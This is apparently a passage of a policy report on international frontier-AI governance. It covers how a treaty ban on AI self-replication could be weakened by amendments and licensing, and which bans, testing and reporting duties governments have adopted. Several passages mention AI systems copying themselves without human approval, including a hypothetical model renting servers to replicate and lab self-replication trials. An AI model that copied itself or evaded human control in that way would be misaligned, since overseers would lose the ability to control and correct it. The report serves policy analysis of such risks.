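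But fixed costs favour large companies. Suppose testing and audits cost $5 million per model. They would add 0.5 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 25 per cent to that of a $20 million one. Thresholds could exempt the smaller developer, but it would face the full cost once it grew enough to compete. Large companies may also be better at influencing the regulator. An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would match safeguards to a published scale of hazards and put independent examiners inside companies. Developers of less dangerous models would face lighter requirements, but examiners who work inside a company for years could become too sympathetic to it.

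A bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated in Congress in October 2026 gives some idea of what one large developer wants. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that the law would regulate Anthropic itself. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, developers would have to test their most powerful models and submit them to independent evaluators, whom they could pay as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws.

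Anthropic's draft bill would not require a licence. The government could block a model only with a judge's approval, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House of Representatives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. If large developers wanted licensing mainly to keep out competitors, we would expect Anthropic to have asked for it. One company's draft is weak evidence, but it suggests that the industry may be less willing to accept licensing than testing and reporting duties.

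### How a ban on self-replication could be diluted

The wording of this red line has already become looser. In Beijing, the scientists wanted no system to be able to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". The example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* covers systems that can replicate or "significantly" improve themselves without "explicit human authorization". The newer wording does not require human assistance, so a company could authorise a model once and let it make copies by itself. No government demanded this change, and the campaign does not endorse any particular wording.

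Negotiators might start with a stricter clause: "No one shall develop or deploy an AI system that can copy itself without human approval and assistance." Each of these hypothetical amendments sounds reasonable.

| Amendment | Argument for it | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Add "except under licence" | Companies may want a model to start copies of itself to share out work | Unlimited copying by a licensed model |
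| Cover only systems that succeed in more than half of standard tests | An occasional success in a laboratory proves little | A model that copies itself half the time |
| Cover only copying onto computers without their owners' permission | The ban should target real harm | A model that rents servers and copies itself onto them |

The first amendment allows a previously forbidden capability under licence. It fits easily into the original clause because a licence looks like a form of human approval. But the official who issues the licence approves the model in general, perhaps months in advance, rather than each copy.

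Under the second amendment, a model's legality would depend on where the threshold is set. In the Fudan trials, Meta's model succeeded exactly half the time, so it would be legal, while Alibaba's would not. If negotiators raised the threshold to 95 per cent, both would be legal. The number of trials matters too. A model with a true success rate of 60 per cent would have more than a one-in-three chance of succeeding five times or fewer in ten trials, and so passing the test. A developer that could repeat the test until it got a good result would almost certainly pass.

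The third amendment leaves a ban on something close to hacking, which is already a crime in most countries. Geneva's ban on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law had the same weakness.

Of the three amendments, only the first needs a regulated tier. Negotiators could add the other two to a ban without one, and the Geneva record suggests they might have to if decisions require consensus. But a regulated tier would make all three easier to defend, because supporters could say that any model outside the ban would still face testing. The European Parliament was able to make a similar argument when it gave up its wider bans on police technology.

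Self-improvement would be even easier to move into the regulated tier, because it has no agreed definition. Lorica (2026) asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* whether the term would cover using a coding agent to improve the software that trains a model. Workshop participants in London said that AI systems were already helping to improve other AI systems, which makes any limit look arbitrary. Companies could reasonably object to a ban that might cover their daily work, and a licence would be the obvious compromise.

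A limit on computing power can weaken without being amended, as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in two years a run just below their limit would produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ calculations today. That is more than twice what they estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025. To prevent this, their draft also bans much of the research that makes training more efficient, which would make the agreement still harder for governments to accept.

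### Drafting safeguards

Negotiators could put the bans in one treaty and licensing in another. This would make it harder to trade a weaker ban for stricter licensing, and the bans would survive if the licensing talks failed. Scher and colleagues expect that governments would spread the contents of their draft over several agreements, as they did with nuclear weapons. But governments could still trade concessions between the two sets of talks. They might also adopt the bans and then never agree on inspections, as happened with biological weapons.

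The Future Society reports that some participants in the London workshop preferred to apply existing chemical, biological and nuclear weapons treaties to AI through court rulings, because they feared that a new treaty might be weaker. This approach protects the wording of existing bans, since nobody has to renegotiate it, but it cannot help with AI self-replication, which no existing arms treaty covers.

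Another option is to fix the ban in the main text and put tests and thresholds in an annex that members can update more easily, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with its lists of chemicals. This works best if the ban can still be applied when the annex is out of date, as a ban on systems that copy themselves without human approval could be. The superintelligence draft is more vulnerable because its general ban relies on the computing limit to determine which training runs are illegal, and the United States and China could agree to raise that limit without any other member's consent.

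Under the draft, the head of the technical body can change the limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both governments accept it. A rule that made the limit easy to lower and hard to raise would protect the ban better. For example, it could let a majority of members lower the limit but require unanimity and a favourable report from independent scientists to raise it.

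Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that governments will want a plausible way out of an agreement because their views on AI may change quickly, and that giving an expert council power over the limit would make some of them less willing to sign. Companies would also work hard to meet any condition for raising the limit, whether or not AI had become safer. None of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed specifies when its restrictions should end, so there is little precedent. Finke recommends keeping the limit for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing it. This would postpone the dispute over those conditions until people knew more, but lobbyists would know when it was coming and could prepare.

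Exceptions need their own limits. The superintelligence draft exempts safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but also any other activity that the head of the technical body considers safe. A closed list would be harder to abuse, especially if each exception had a maximum size and an expiry date. For example, a treaty on self-replication could let approved laboratories study it for a year at a time, on computers with no outside connection. National security would be the hardest exception to limit. Participants in the London workshop expected governments to invoke it and to claim that superficial human oversight was enough.

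A treaty could also state that no licence excuses a breach of the ban. This would defeat the first amendment in the table, because a company whose licensed model copied itself without approval would still have broken the law. But companies want licences partly for legal protection, so a licence without it would be worth less to them, and their governments would have less reason to accept the regulated tier.

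The largest exception is the right to leave. Finke suggests four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, and members would need time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. The landmine ban requires six months' notice. A longer period would give the remaining members more warning but make joining riskier for a government that feared being overtaken.

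## What governments have accepted on frontier AI

No government has had to vote on a package of frontier AI red lines and licensing, so the evidence of what governments would accept comes from their laws, the declarations they have signed and their ministers' statements.

### Bans and duties in twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Five researchers searched official texts published by 30 July 2026, including guidance and draft bills. They recorded clauses on four subjects: assessing serious risks, testing models, prohibitions, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where a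 completed search had found no such clause. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

The paper is a draft based on a hand-picked sample, and it leaves out defence and national security. One of its authors works for The Future Society, which helps run the red lines campaign, although the findings are discouraging for the campaign.

Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions. Ninety forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability whatever the user intends, and 13 forbid a harmful result. The red lines debate is largely about capabilities, but only a fifth of the capability bans, or about five, are binding law, and two fifths include a way to detect breaches. About half of the bans on uses are binding law, and about half include a way to detect breaches. None of the 127 prohibitions specifies a level of capability at which it takes effect.

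| Red-line subject | National bans found |
|---|---|
| Manipulation, children's safety and human rights | All but one of the bans in the EU, Brazil, Taiwan and the UK |
| Loss of control | A small group, nearly three quarters of them Emirati |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | One |
| Offensive cyber capability | None |
| Autonomous control of critical infrastructure | None |

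Jurisdictions that address the same danger forbid different things, which leaves treaty negotiators little common wording to copy. On loss of control, for example, Emirati ethics guidelines rule out AI that hurts or deceives people on its own. New South Wales, Australia, limits self-replication and provides for a kill switch, while India's guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions.

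The regulated tier is also weak. The study found 136 clauses on testing in sixteen jurisdictions, but only six are binding. Two of the six apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. (The paper's abstract counts only the EU clause.) Ninety of the 136 allow self-assessment. Outside the EU, no developer in the sample has a binding duty to report serious incidents.

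In this count, about half the bans on uses are binding, compared with 4 per cent of the testing clauses. This does not show that governments prefer bans. Legislators often placed bans in criminal or online safety law, where police and regulators were already in place. Testing frontier models requires new expertise, and many governments have built safety institutes before imposing duties on anyone. Of the eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates models, only the EU gave that body power to act on its findings.

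### What the summits produced

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement on frontier AI. The signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Singapore, but not China. According to the OECD post *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, they committed to identifying risk thresholds that developers must not cross without effective mitigation. The statement fits more naturally in the regulated tier than among the multilateral red lines where the post lists it, because a developer could cross a threshold after reducing the risk.

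Governments had hoped to discuss proposals for the thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris declaration contained no thresholds, bans or licensing. China signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom still declined, for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation, while the British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. We can infer little from either refusal about how a government would respond to a specific prohibition.

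India hosted the next summit in 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that international meetings had by then shifted from safety and governance to sovereignty, investment and adoption.

The UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. It is a forum for discussion and cannot impose rules. In November 2026 the UN secretary-general was still requesting a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, so the Dialogue had evidently not produced one.

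The most widely endorsed AI ban predates all of these meetings. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* notes that all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a prohibition on social scoring and mass surveillance, in a nonbinding 2021 recommendation. They included China, which uses facial recognition extensively in public places, but not the United States, which was not a member at the time. The recommendation shows how many governments will endorse a prohibition that carries no inspections or penalties.

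No government appears to have endorsed the campaign's own call. Its signatories are organisations and individuals, including eleven former heads of state and ministers.

### From licences to published plans

CSIS reports that OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. Most governments and legislatures have since accepted much less. CSIS compared six American state bills with the EU's code of practice, the commitments twenty companies made in Seoul, and a proposal from Anthropic. Four duties recur throughout: a developer must write a safety framework, publish at least a summary of it, assess its models' risks, and take steps to reduce them. Under most of these frameworks, the developer, rather than a licensing authority, decides whether those steps are good enough, and outsiders can criticise the decision if the developer has published enough detail.

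American state legislatures dropped the more demanding proposals. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill, S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills has that requirement. In September 2025 he signed S.B. 53, which requires developers to disclose their safety measures, and New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that year. Earlier versions of both would have required developers to hire outside evaluators, but the final texts only require them to disclose whether they did. Illinois has since approved a law, S.B. 315, that makes outside evaluation compulsory.

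These laws cover several of the same dangers as the red lines. All the American bills that CSIS compared cover chemical, biological and nuclear risks and cyberattacks, and most cover loss of control. The bills treat these as risks for developers to assess and reduce, and the twenty jurisdictions in the other study have almost no bans on them. Legislators, then, have so far found regulation easier than prohibition for the most serious dangers.

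### The American government's position

The Trump administration has tried to limit even these state laws. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge them in court and outlined possible cuts to federal funding for states with "onerous" AI rules, according to CSIS.

The administration came closest to licensing in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said the White House was studying an order under which such models would be released only "after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June only created a voluntary system for companies to give the government early access to models. Government testers now have agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

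On 29 September President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, stresses that it is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. Companies are to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check their controls, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. They choose their own auditors, and the accord sets no common test.

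One commitment in the accord resembles a red line. The companies promised to stop their models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways". This pairs a kind of behavioural prohibition with auditing, but neither is legally binding, and the word "unintended" means a company could still build a model that hacks on purpose. The accord does suggest that the administration objects less to the content of safety duties than to making them compulsory.

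Trump has also refused to slow development. After meeting President Xi Jinping in September, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American AI to China because "we're leading by a lot", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

### China and the talks with Washington

China already combines prohibition with a requirement for proof before release in its domestic rules, though mainly to control speech. According to the OECD post, providers of generative AI in China must demonstrate that their models will not produce prohibited content on sensitive topics. China's AI Safety Governance Framework also recommends avoiding or strictly controlling some high-risk applications, but it is not binding. Beijing evidently has no objection in principle to checking models before the public can use them, but that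 does not mean it would accept foreign inspectors.

In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. The channel depends on domestic regulation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. New York's law already sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting, but the United States has no federal equivalent.

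Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both accounts. Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but did not say what these were or when they would take effect, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). China promised more cooperation on AI in its summary, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

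If Bessent's account is right, the United States and China, the two main builders of frontier AI, have orally accepted a red line that would go further than their earlier agreement on human control over nuclear weapons. But in Geneva that same week, the United States proposed non-binding guidelines for autonomous weapons, so an oral agreement about military AI is poor evidence that the United States would sign a treaty. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

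### Governments asking for more

Several governments without a leading developer went further in the autumn of 2026.

Britain has come closest to asking for both tiers. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also wants governments to agree that developers should report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage risks. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and hopes to include all this in a "Manchester Compact".

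Burnham's line is a principle so far, since it does not specify which systems would be illegal. Britain has not adopted a matching policy at home. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a ministerial answer of 28 September, says existing regulators will deal with most AI systems at the point of use, which leaves model training largely unregulated. The government plans to seek an international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

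Hungary's proposal is nearer to licensing, although developers would not need permission to begin. Hungary wants the EU to create a team of experts who could join developers' work during training and testing, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop a model. Its technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, said on 1 December that companies' voluntary promises were not enough, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). Other ministers at the same Brussels meeting were less specific. France wanted Europe to help shape safety rules, while Germany's minister emphasised the need to catch up with the leading developers, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which relays a Politico report.

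Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety in September. According to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026), Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thought it was too late to ask for a pause and preferred institutions that could set safeguards and standards.

On 9 November a group of governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, backed a French appeal for independent testing, incident reporting and ways to interrupt a model. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French announcement mentioned no timetable or penalties, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could monitor models in different ways.

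### Who might accept both tiers

| Government | Prohibitions | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Binding, mostly on uses | Binding duties for the most capable models, but no licence |
| United States | Reported oral agreement with China on military AI | Voluntary nationally, binding in some states |
| China | Binding on AI-generated content | Proof about content required from providers at home |
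| United Kingdom | Wants a principle of human control | Wants international standards, has no AI law yet |
| Singapore | Considers it too late for a pause | Proposes a UN convention |
| South Korea | Mostly restrictions rather than bans | Binding duties on developers |

France, Germany and Italy are the clearest examples of governments accepting bans while resisting regulation. In 2023 they supported an AI Act with bans but opposed binding rules for foundation models. In Schwab and colleagues' study, Peru and Switzerland have prohibitions but no rules on testing, risk assessment or incident reporting, which may only mean that they have not legislated yet. South Korea and Singapore, by contrast, have put more effort into standards and duties than into bans, though neither has rejected frontier AI red lines.

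We can only infer how these governments would respond to an offer of both tiers. Singapore seems the most likely to be won over by a regulated tier, since it has asked for the institutions it would need. But in Geneva, Singapore held back from a treaty that the main military powers would not join, and it might apply the same reasoning to AI.

Most of the other middle powers would lose little from licensing, because the companies that needed licences would be American or Chinese. Countries with ambitious AI companies of their own, such as France, would have more to lose. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the American government issued a directive blocking non-Americans' access to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model. A treaty could guarantee its members access to models that had passed agreed tests, which a list of bans could not do.

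The United States would probably oppose international licensing. It appears willing to state a narrow military red line and to encourage audits, but licensing would give other governments a say over its companies and perhaps a view of their work, which Trump has said he does not want. Incident reporting and audits by approved private firms would be smaller concessions. China might accept more inspection in return for advanced chips, but neither country has offered that trade, and Washington has been restricting the chips further.

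American policy has also changed with the president. The United States signed the Seoul statement in 2024 under Joe Biden and refused a vaguer declaration nine months later under Donald Trump. The change had nothing to do with whether anyone had paired bans with regulation, and another election could reverse it.

The Manchester Compact may be the first real test. The Seoul and Paris texts needed only willing signatories, so a government that disliked one could decline to sign. The G20 normally works by consensus, which would let the United States, China or Russia insist on removing a prohibition. But consensus there is a custom, and in 2025 the other leaders adopted a declaration in Johannesburg despite an American boycott. Britain could do the same with a stricter text if it were willing to go without American support.
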